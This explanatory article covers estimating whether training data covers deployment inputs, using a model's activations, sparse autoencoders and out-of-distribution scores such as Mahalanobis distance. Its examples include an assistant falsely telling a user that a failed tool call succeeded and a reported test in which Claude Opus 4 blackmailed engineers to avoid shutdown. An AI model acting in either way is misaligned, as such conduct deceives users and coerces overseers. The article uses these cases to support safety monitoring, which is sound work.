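# Measuring whether training data covers deployment situations, using a model's internal representations

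## What it means for training data to cover a situation

Training-data coverage is the degree to which the requests a language model receives after release have similar examples in its training data. When a request has no similar examples, the model has to extrapolate, and its test results do little to predict how it will respond. Researchers can estimate coverage by comparing the numbers the model computes internally for a new input with those it computes for its training examples. An operator can use this estimate to send unfamiliar requests to a human reviewer before the model's answer causes harm.

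An assistant that keeps a to-do list by calling a software tool might be fine-tuned only on conversations in which the call succeeds and the assistant tells the user so. When a call returns an error in deployment, the assistant might still tell the user that "buy groceries" is now on the list, since no training example showed what to say after a failed call. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this case that involves a guard model, a classifier trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. Every tool call in the guard model's training data succeeded and was labeled "safe", so the guard model lets the false report through. A check on whether the conversation resembles the training data could catch it, although false reports of this kind were among the hardest failures in the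 paper's benchmark to detect.

### Pretraining and post-training

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of web pages, books and code. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it on demonstrations of good replies and using reinforcement learning to reward replies that people or automated graders prefer. Most of the behavior that makes an assistant safe to use, such as refusing a dangerous request or admitting that an action failed, comes from post-training.

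A situation can be common in pretraining and absent from post-training. The web is full of error messages, bug reports and forum threads about broken software, so a pretrained model can interpret a failed tool call. But the post-training data may contain no example of an assistant telling a user that a tool call failed. Feng and colleagues test for failures that are missing only from the post-training data. They argue that this gap is the one that matters, because guard models learn during post-training which behaviour is acceptable.

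The description "unlike the training data" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which data. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to a reference set, the particular training or fine-tuning examples we compare it with. The failed call is OOD relative to the to-do assistant's fine-tuning data but ordinary relative to its pretraining data.

### Representations and sparse features

Comparing inputs by how a model processes them requires a numerical description of each input. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and computes 4,096 activations per token at each layer. The representation of an input is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, often taken at the last token so that inputs of any length give a single vector.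 Inputs that the model processes in similar ways tend to have nearby vectors. The support of the reference set is the region where the vectors of its examples fall.

A single activation seldom has a meaning that a person can name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the whole vector as a handful of active features from a large dictionary, and many of those features do correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, give the usual form. An encoder multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ and sets negative results to zero, which gives the feature activations $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW)$. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features alone, $\hat{x} = zW^\top$. Training minimises

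$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error and the right-hand term penalises the use of many features at once. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, enforce sparsity more directly and keep only the largest 50 or 100 features for each token. Their dictionary for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 entries per layer, sixteen times the number of activations, so fewer than one feature in 600 is active at any moment.

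Suppose, as a toy example, that the activation vector has three numbers and the dictionary has four features: "tool call" points along (1, 0, 0), "error message" along (0, 1, 0), "success message" along (0, −1, 0) and "polite tone" along (0, 0, 1). A conversation with a failed tool call has the vector (3, 2, 0.5). The encoder computes 3 for "tool call", 2 for "error message", 0.5 for "polite tone" and −2 for "success message", which becomes zero. If the SAE keeps only the two largest values, the decoder returns (3, 2, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.5² = 0.25, and the description no longer includes the polite tone. A coverage measure that relies on an SAE's features misses anything the SAE fails to reconstruct.

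In the to-do assistant's fine-tuning data, the features "tool call" and "success message" would be active repeatedly, but "error message" would never be active. Li and colleagues call a feature missing when it is active in data from the target domain but in none of the training examples. The missing feature here has a name, so a developer can see what to add, which a distance between vectors alone would not show.

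### Coverage depends on three choices

Coverage depends on a reference set, a distribution of deployment inputs and a measure of similarity. All three must be fixed before we can say whether a chat is covered, because changing any one can reverse the answer.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues varies each in turn. They built detectors from harmless English training conversations and set the thresholds to flag 1% of new harmless conversations from the same source. One detector used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation lies from the average training example, relative to the spread of the training data. Another used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model tuned on the training conversations predicts the words of a new one. They then machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili.

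| Reference set | Deployment inputs | Similarity measure | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English chats | English chats | Mahalanobis distance | 1% |
| English chats | Swahili chats | Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| English chats | Swahili chats | Perplexity | 10.9% |
| English chats plus 20 in Swahili | Swahili chats | Mahalanobis distance | 7.6% |

Each detector was paired with a guard model, but the guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili chats, so the measures of unfamiliarity raised the alarms. Adding twenty examples was enough to bring a whole language mostly inside the support. The gap between 98.4% and 10.9% is more awkward because the inputs and training data are the same and only the measure differs.

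*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that training data cannot determine behaviour on inputs outside its support, meaning those to which it assigns no probability. To apply the argument to the to-do assistant, suppose one company wants it to report a failed call at once, and another wants it to retry silently first. Both want the same behaviour on successful calls. If the training data contains only successful calls, both companies supply identical data, and any procedure that learns from this data alone must give them the same assistant. On each failed call, that assistant does the wrong thing for at least one company, so one of them gets the wrong behaviour on at least half of all failed calls, however good the training procedure is.

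The proof assumes a learner with no other source of information. A pretrained model has a great deal of other information and will often respond sensibly to a failed call. But the fine-tuning data did not teach that behaviour, and a developer who has only tested the model on similar data has no evidence about it.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and harmful

Whether an input is unfamiliar, whether the model will err on it and whether the error would hurt anyone are separate questions. Harmless Swahili chats are unfamiliar relative to an English-only reference set, but a capable multilingual model may answer them correctly. The invented to-do entry is both unfamiliar and wrong, and the harm depends on what the user was relying on the list for. Forgetting groceries is a nuisance, but missing a dose of medicine could be dangerous.

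Errors also occur on familiar inputs. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of a model trained before 2023 that is asked "Which team does Messi play for?" It may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami, which he joined that year. The question could match a training example word for word. Its representation would then match too, so measuring its distance from the training data would not reveal the error.

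Statisticians separate these cases by which part of the data has changed. They write $p(x)$ for the distribution of inputs and $p(y \mid x)$ for the distribution of right answers given an input. In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The failed tool call is an example, because "report truthfully what the tool returned" was already the correct rule and only the tool's output is new. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, as it did when Messi moved. Coverage measures compare inputs with inputs, so they can detect covariate shift but not pure concept shift. An assistant that quotes last month's refund policy is also failing because of concept shift, so its operator needs a dated record of the policy more than a better detector.

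Even for a change in inputs, a detector may measure something other than what its user wants to know. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with full confidence, because low uncertainty means only that one label fits much better than the other. Distance in representation space can also fail to flag the airplane, because a classifier need not represent differences that its training task never required. This criticism concerns classifiers with a fixed list of classes. A language model learns far more distinctions in pretraining, though fine-tuning can blur some of them.

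### Two ways to grade a detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score rises as an input becomes less like the reference set. To test whether the score helps catch failures, researchers compute it for cases whose outcomes they already know. For example, suppose five familiar, safe conversations have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and five failures have scores of 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen safe case. Five failures and five safe cases make 25 pairs, and the failure scores higher in 22 of them. In the other three, the safe conversation that scored 8 is paired with failures that scored 5, 6 and 7. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88. It would be 1 if every failure scored higher than every safe case, and 0.5 for guessing.

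Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of failures a detector catches when its threshold is set by how many false alarms an operator will tolerate. If one safe conversation in five may trigger the alarm, the threshold can be just above 4, and the detector catches all five failures, for a recall of 100% at a 20% false positive rate. If no safe conversation may trigger it, the threshold has to be raised to 8 to exclude one odd but harmless conversation. The detector then catches only the failures at 9 and 10, so recall drops to 40%, while the AUROC is still 0.88.

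Deployed systems handle so many harmless conversations that only low false positive rates are practical, so recall at such a rate is more informative for monitoring than AUROC. Feng and colleagues use a rate of 1%. They set the threshold $t$ so that the score $S$ satisfies $P(S(x) > t) = 0.01$ over 2,160 familiar safe conversations, which means about 22 of them score above $t$. Recall is the share of failures with $S(x) > t$. AUROC is still useful for showing that a score carries no information. In their study of OOD detection, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537, close to chance, because the dogs' representations fell among those of the cats.

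### From unknown classes to uncovered behaviour

Research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in neural networks began with classifiers. Most classifiers are built on the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this the closed-world assumption. A classifier with ten classes will assign one of the ten to any input. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating an input as suspect when the classifier's highest class probability is low. Within two years, other researchers were measuring distances between internal features instead.

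The methods moved to text largely through dialogue systems. A banking bot built to handle a fixed set of customer intents needs to detect requests that match none of them. Lang and colleagues report a 2020 comparison in which pretrained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, detected out-of-distribution (OOD) text best, while older kinds of model often did worse than chance. Most later work on OOD detection with language models builds on the finding that representations learned from broad pretraining are well suited to this task.

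A general assistant does not choose from a fixed set of classes, so a new kind of request is not a new class, as it would be for a classifier. But the assistant can still face a situation in which it is able to act and has not been trained to act well. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains that pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training does, so a model ends up with many capabilities that safety training did not cover. The paper uses this to explain why some disguised harmful requests succeed, but the point applies equally to honest users with unusual problems. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) states the assumption developers rely on here, that a model trained on selected examples of good behaviour will also behave well in the relevant real-world situations.

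There is reason to think the mismatch will not go away on its own for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that the relation between a task and its safe execution can be more complex than the relation between the task and its execution alone. An agent may therefore succeed at new tasks without doing them safely. If that is right, training data must cover situations more densely for safety than for competence, and a developer learns little about whether a model does new tasks safely from seeing it do them well.

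Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found such a gap in its own training data. In a fictional test scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. The great majority of Claude 4's alignment data was ordinary chat without tool use, while the test cast the model as an agent. They hypothesize that a model without enough safety coverage falls back on what it learned to expect in pretraining, in this case from stories about dangerous machines. Two results together make this plausible, though they don't rule out other explanations. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a similar scenario had a name other than Claude, and further training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them aimed at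 blackmail, made misbehaviour rarer. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, although only Haiku 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like it.

The most efficient remedy was training data that looked very different from the test. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, with no tools and no threat to the assistant. Three million tokens of these chats improved the test result as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios written to resemble the test. A similarity measure based only on format would have scored the advice chats as providing no support for the agentic case.

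## Choosing the reference data, the model version and the layer

Before computing any coverage score for the to-do assistant, a developer chooses which training examples to use as the reference set, which tokens to represent, which version of the model to run and which layer to read. The coverage estimate depends on each of these choices.

### Reference data

Supervised fine-tuning data is the most convenient to use. Each example pairs a prompt with a reply that the model should imitate, so both can go into the reference set unchanged. Preference data needs more care because each prompt has two replies, and training pushes the model towards the one that graders preferred and away from the other. Suppose a rejected reply tells the user that "buy groceries" is on the list after a failed tool call. If the reference set includes that reply, a deployed assistant that makes the same false claim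 will look familiar. A developer who plans to score replies should therefore keep the prompt and leave out the rejected reply.

The reference data for a guard model is different because the model has to recognise bad examples as well as good ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses the guard model's training set as the reference. It computes one average vector for the safe examples and another for the unsafe ones, then scores a new input by its distance to the nearer average. A well-known attack therefore counts as familiar, and the guard model classifies it as usual.

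Reinforcement learning leaves no fixed dataset, because the developer supplies prompts and a way of grading, and the model writes the replies. Every update changes the model, so the same prompt produces different replies early and late in training. These replies are lost unless someone saves them. The prompts alone are a poor substitute when the model is an agent. "Add groceries to my list" can lead to a successful tool call or a timeout, and only the saved trajectory shows which one the model encountered.

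A useful log contains the full text of each trajectory, including tool outputs, along with the reward, the training step and the versions of the environment and the grader. The developer does not need to store activations, since the final model can process the saved text again. The rewards matter because a situation may appear hundreds of times without the model ever earning a good grade, so the data covers the situation but contains no example of the right behaviour. Saving only a random sample takes less storage but loses rare cases. If one trajectory in 10,000 contains a failed call, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

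An outside auditor usually has neither a model's training data nor its activations. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a detector from public material. They used three public text encoders to convert about 40,000 harmless prompts from three open instruction datasets to vectors, then flagged texts that sat in unusual positions relative to those vectors. On OffensEval, a collection of tweets, the detector flagged 2% of the harmless prompts when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the offensive texts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. But the harmless texts were instructions and the offensive ones were tweets, so some of this success may come from distinguishing tweets from instructions. A public reference set can show whether a request is typical of harmless use, but not whether a particular company's model was trained on anything similar.

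If the company has published both the base model and the fine-tuned one, the auditor can also compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to a text. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses this method. Fine-tuning makes texts like its training data more probable, so a text whose probability rises little is probably unlike that data. The method needs no training examples, but it requires running two models, and Ganguly and colleagues object that it also assumes the base model knows about every kind of anomaly. It is harder to apply to chat models because developers often train only on the replies, so the probability of a user's prompt may hardly change even if the training data contained similar prompts.

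### Tokens and pooling

Most scores need a single vector per input, and pooling makes one out of the vectors of all the tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares three common ways of doing it:

- Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector. In a model that reads from left to right, this is the only vector that can reflect the whole text.
- Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens, which dilutes anything present in only a few of them.
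- Max pooling takes the largest value of each activation across the text, which preserves brief signals but is sensitive to outliers.

In that study, last-token pooling worked best for recognising environmental content in sentences, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content. The choice of pooling made a large difference in *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), where Qwen2.5-14B sorted banking questions with 34.5% accuracy using last-token pooling and 85.4% using mean pooling. The order reversed for next-token prediction, with 91.0% for last-token pooling and 53.9% for mean pooling.

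The vectors for the reference examples and the deployment inputs need to come from the same token positions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits a direction to last-token vectors, then applies it to every token and keeps the highest score. This did worse than scoring only the last token in every case the paper tabulates.

The developer must also choose whether to represent the prompt alone or the prompt with the reply. A score computed just before the assistant's turn can be used to stop a bad reply before anyone sees it. In the to-do example, the conversation already contains the tool's error message at that point, so the situation can look unfamiliar before the assistant replies. Scoring the reply can catch a strange answer to an ordinary request, but only after the model has produced it. It makes sense to compute the two scores separately, because a long reply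 would outweigh a short prompt in a combined score.

Averaging is riskiest for agents, because one unusual step can nearly disappear among many ordinary ones. If 199 steps of a 200-step trajectory lie exactly at the reference mean and one lies 20 units away, the average lies only 0.1 units from the mean. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones, where the harmful part may be a small fraction of the text. The paper's new designs take the maximum over single tokens, or over averages of ten neighbouring tokens. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) similarly computes a Mahalanobis distance at each token position of a robot-control model and keeps the largest.

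Taking the maximum also has a drawback, because long trajectories have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each ordinary step independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a trajectory of 200 ordinary steps has an 87% chance of exceeding it at least once. The developer therefore has to set the threshold using whole trajectories of realistic length.

### Feature collapse

The base model and the fine-tuned model can represent the same input differently. Fine-tuning can give an unfamiliar input nearly the same representation as a familiar one, a failure known as feature collapse.

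Suppose a base model represents each to-do request by two numbers. The first is 2 for adding an item and −2 for deleting one. The second is 1 if the tool call succeeded and −1 if it failed. A developer then fine-tunes the model to label requests "add" or "delete", using only successful calls. The first number is enough to get every label right, and the second is always 1, so the training doesn't reward the network for preserving differences in the second number, and the network may end up multiplying it by zero. If it does, a failed "add" request and a successful one, which were two units apart at (2, −1) and (2, 1) before fine-tuning, will both be at (2, 0). Any distance-based detector will then treat the failed call as if it were in the training data.

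van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, produced this effect in a network that separated two clusters of points on a plane. The network squeezed the plane almost into a line, and a point that had been far from both clusters landed among the data of one of them. They then trained image classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested whether the features could expose pictures of house numbers. Without a constraint against collapse, one method had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing. With the constraint it reached 0.959. The two versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

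Both versions classified familiar images accurately (93.6% and 95.7%). Good test accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model's features are suitable for measuring coverage.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state what a network $f$ must satisfy to avoid the problem. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \le d(f(x_1), f(x_2)) \le K_U\, d(x_1, x_2),$$

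where $d$ measures distance (between inputs or between features, as appropriate) and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The left-hand inequality keeps different inputs apart. The right-hand one stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features. Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and with spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can stretch a vector. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the benefit to the residual connections. Language models already have these, which is some reason to expect milder collapse, though it's no guarantee.

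### The base model or the fine-tuned one

Studies differ on which version of a language model detects unfamiliar text better. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) tested RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, before and after fine-tuning it as a classifier. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested the much larger LLaMA models and fine-tuned one of them to output the label as text. The table gives AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance.

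| Study and model | Reference set | Unfamiliar inputs | Base | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues, RoBERTa | Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| Uppaal and colleagues, RoBERTa | Some news categories | Other news categories | 0.550 | 0.877 |
| Liu and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | Film reviews | Texts from other datasets | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| Liu and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | Half of a set of banking requests | The other half | 0.896 | 0.958 |

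The base model detects unfamiliar texts well when the whole domain changes, and fine-tuning helps when new kinds of request appear within a familiar domain. Uppaal and colleagues explain this by how the models cluster texts. A pretrained model puts each domain in its own cluster. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into one per label, which separates new categories from old ones but leaves gaps where texts from other domains can fall. More training made detecting those texts harder. With one training method, the AUROC for the sentence pairs fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten.

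In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) concluded that fine-tuning is crucial, and their tests fit the same pattern. They tried to detect requests that a dialogue system doesn't support, most of which resemble requests it does support. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.984 on one dataset, but it still accepted "read my friend's text message" as a supported request because the reference set contained requests to send texts.

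Two results complicate the choice of model version for modern assistants. Without any fine-tuning, the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, scored 0.951 on the banking requests, almost as high as the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, so the choice may matter less for larger models. Liu and colleagues also found that distances stayed more useful when they trained the model to write labels than when they trained a separate classifier on top of it. Assistants also learn by writing text, so their representations may collapse less than those of the older classifiers did.

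The published results suggest which version to try first, but the developer still has to test both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. A failed tool call is a new event in a familiar domain, which seems to favour the fine-tuned model. However, fine-tuning separated the news categories and banking requests with the help of labels, and no label in the to-do data distinguishes success from failure. Feng and colleagues got better detection from a guard model's activations than from a pretrained model's, but guard models are trained on safety labels.

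### Sparse features after fine-tuning

Developers often have a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model and want to use it to study the assistant built from that model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose by only 7–8%, and most of the rise came from the change to chat text rather than the change of model.

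The features remained usable after chat training, but they became active in different places. Galichin and colleagues ran the versions from before and after chat training on the same text and selected the 13–17% of tokens where the activations differed most. On those tokens, the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. In one model, they listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions in each version, and only five appeared on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat version's 64 features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, so the newly active features contributed to refusal.

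An SAE trained on an earlier version of the model can be good enough for measuring coverage, but feature counts from that version have to be recomputed so that the same model version processes both the reference data and the deployment data. If a developer collects reference features with the base model and deployment features with the chat model, a feature may look missing from the training data merely because fine-tuning changed when it becomes active.

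### Length, language and format

A detector can appear to recognise unfamiliar content when it is measuring a simpler property, such as text length. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested an internal-state detector on spam messages and got an AUROC of 0.919. Spam and ordinary messages differ in length, so Saghir grouped the texts by length and drew equal numbers of each kind from every group. The AUROC fell to 0.530. On jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, it fell from 0.836 to 0.455. Matching left only 30% of the spam dataset's texts in one of the analyses, and the result applies only to lengths that both kinds share.

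Language and format need the same treatment. If every familiar conversation in a test is in English and every failed tool call is in Swahili, a high score is no evidence that the method can detect failed tool calls. The developer can translate some of the familiar conversations, or put both groups into the same chat template. Numerical precision can also affect the score. When Liu and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B to 8-bit numbers, the AUROC on film reviews dropped from 0.991 to 0.955. Tests should use the same precision as the deployed model.

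### Comparing layers on held-out groups

Layers differ as much as model versions do, and researchers have no agreed default. *AdaptiveGuard* reads the second-to-last layer, while Kramár and colleagues read one from the middle. A developer can choose by experiment:

1. Pick several kinds of situation that the training data is known to contain, such as failed tool calls, one particular tool and one language. Remove them from the reference set.
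2. Assign some of these groups to development and the rest to a final test. Set aside familiar conversations for each as well.
3. For each combination of model version, layer and pooling, measure how many development cases the score catches at a 1% false positive rate, after matching for length, language and format.
4. Fix the best combination, then run it once on the final test groups.

Training on a group can still affect the model's activations after the group is removed from the reference set. For example, if the assistant has already trained on failed calls, its activations may represent them better than those of an assistant trained without them, which would make the test too easy. A stricter test is to fine-tune a copy of the model on data that excludes the group. This requires an extra training run, so a developer might do it only for the most important groups.

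The final test is necessary because the best of many options will look good partly by luck. A model with 36 layers, two versions and three kinds of pooling gives 216 combinations. Saghir kept separate examples for fitting the reference, choosing features and confirming the result. On the confirmation data, all four main results went in the same direction but were weaker, and two were no longer distinguishable from chance. Kramár and colleagues go further and draw their test data from different distributions than their validation data, including long prompts not used at any earlier stage. This is closer to deployment, where unfamiliar inputs will be ones the developer did not anticipate.

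Step 3 should use the distance score itself to choose the layer. A layer can contain the information needed to separate familiar from unfamiliar cases and still give misleading distances, so the common shortcut of picking the layer where a trained classifier best separates them can fail. On hate speech, Saghir's labelled classifier had an AUROC of 0.644, while distance computed from the same features had 0.444, which means that hateful texts tended to look more familiar than harmless ones. This can happen when the unfamiliar group is tightly packed. If familiar examples lie at −3 and 3, their mean is 0 and each is 3 units from it. Unfamiliar examples at 1 and 2 have a different mean, yet both are closer to 0 than any familiar example. A classifier trained with labels could learn to pick out the region between 1 and 2, but a detector that flags large distances would flag the familiar examples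 instead.

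## Scoring how far one input lies from the training data

Once a developer has chosen a reference set, a model version and a layer, each reference example and deployment input can be represented as a vector. An OOD score summarises in one number how a deployment input compares with the reference examples. Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and nearest-neighbour distance all measure distance between vectors. Perplexity uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text, and a recent score uses the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). These scores often disagree about the same input, and each misses certain kinds of unfamiliar input because of how it is calculated.

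### Mahalanobis distance

Computing an input's Mahalanobis distance from the average reference example takes three steps:

1. Compute the representation $z_i$ of each of the $N$ reference examples and average them to get the mean $\mu$.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i - \mu)(z_i - \mu)^\top$, which records how much the examples vary in each direction and which activations vary together.
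3. Score a new input with representation $z$ by

$$M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

Many papers leave out the square root, which changes the numbers but not the ranking.

Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated numbers with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) scores 3/2 = 1.5, and the point (0, 1.5) scores 1.5/0.5 = 3. The first point is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but reference examples vary widely along the first number, so a value of 3 is not unusual there. Hardly any reference example is 1.5 units from the mean along the second.

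In a real model the directions of high and low spread seldom line up with single activations. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rewrite the squared distance as a sum over the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are directions along which the reference data is uncorrelated:

$$M^2(z) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}.$$

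Here $D$ is the number of activations, $l_d$ is how far the input lies from the mean along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the reference set along that direction.

The method needs so much data because it divides by $\lambda_d$. Once their mean is subtracted, $N$ examples can vary in at most $N - 1$ directions. If a developer has 1,000 examples and a layer with 4,096 activations, at least 3,097 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero, and the formula divides by zero. Avoiding this takes at least 4,097 examples. Even then, the smallest variances are greatly underestimated, so trivial deviations in those directions dominate the score. The covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate accurately from a few thousand examples.

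The usual remedy is to regularise the covariance by adding a small constant to every variance. Saghir adds 0.001 when fitting to 200–250 reference examples, although that detector uses only nine features per input. The size of the constant matters because, along a direction with zero estimated variance, a deviation of 0.1 adds 10 to the squared distance if the constant is 0.001, but only 0.1 if it is 0.1. A developer can choose the constant using the same development groups used to choose the layer. Another option is to keep only the directions with the most variance, but this ignores anything unusual in the rest.

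The distance takes modest compute and memory. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, needed 40 seconds to fit it for a text generator and 3 milliseconds to score each input. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, object that the number of operations needed to invert $\Sigma$ grows with the cube of the dimension. At 4,096 dimensions that is about 69 billion multiplications, which take an ordinary processor seconds and are needed only once. The stored matrix takes up about 67 megabytes. Their objection matters more when a detector keeps a separate matrix for each of many classes.

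One proposed score projects the data onto random directions, finds the share of training examples on each side of the new input, and averages the smaller share over all directions. An input at the edge of the data has almost all the examples on one side, so its average is low. The score doesn't require a matrix inverse. It improved AUROC by about 3 points over earlier methods on text classifiers, the only kind of model tested.

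A raw Mahalanobis distance is hard to interpret without knowing the dimension. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning (2021)* relies on the fact that if the reference vectors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-square distribution. In 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary example would then be about 64 units from the mean, and almost none would be beyond 67, so a distance of 60 would not be unusually large. But real representations may not be Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested whether an image classifier's features were Gaussian, and the test rejected this for every class. Setting the threshold using familiar examples held out from the fit is therefore safer than calculating it from the chi-square distribution.

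The backward ranking in Saghir's hate-speech test follows from the formula. A group's average squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of the group's centre from that mean plus the group's spread around its own centre. A group with a distant centre can therefore get a low average score if its spread is small. To test this explanation, Saghir moved the hateful texts' vectors away from their own centre until their spread matched that of the harmless texts, which raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. On spam, where the unfamiliar texts had the larger spread, equalising the spreads lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. The adjustment helps to explain the failure, but it can't be used to fix a deployed detector because it requires knowing which texts are unfamiliar.

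### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Summing over directions can also hide the signal when an input is unusual in a hundred relevant directions but ordinary in thousands of irrelevant ones, because random variation in the irrelevant directions can swamp the difference. Ren and colleagues found this in a classifier trained on 100 kinds of image and tested on ten other kinds. The unfamiliar images stood out in the 120 directions of greatest variance. They looked like the familiar images in the remaining directions, which still contributed much of the total, and the AUROC was only 0.750.

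Their solution was to subtract the distance to a second, broader distribution, called the background:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = M^2_{\text{ref}}(z) - M^2_{\text{bg}}(z).$$

Directions in which the reference set and the background vary in the same way cancel out. In the image test, this raised the AUROC to 0.811.

Suppose one direction in a to-do assistant's representation encodes topic and another encodes writing style. Both the reference set and the background have mean (0, 0). The reference set has variance 1 in both directions. The background has variance 1 for style but 25 for topic, because it covers many topics. The table compares a request that is unusual only in style with one that is unusual only in topic.

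| Input | Squared distance to reference | Squared distance to background | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd style, (0, 4) | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Odd topic, (3, 0) | 9 | 0.36 | 8.64 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance ranks the odd style as more unfamiliar, and the relative version ranks the odd topic higher.

The original method fitted one mean per class and used the whole training set as the background. A text generator has no classes, so in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fitted the reference distribution to the fine-tuning data and the background to a broad web corpus. They fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC articles, then fitted each distribution to 10,000 texts. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, switching from plain to relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828. On Reddit stories,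 where plain distance already worked well, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.998. Subtracting a background therefore helps most when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones, such as failed tool calls that resemble successful ones.

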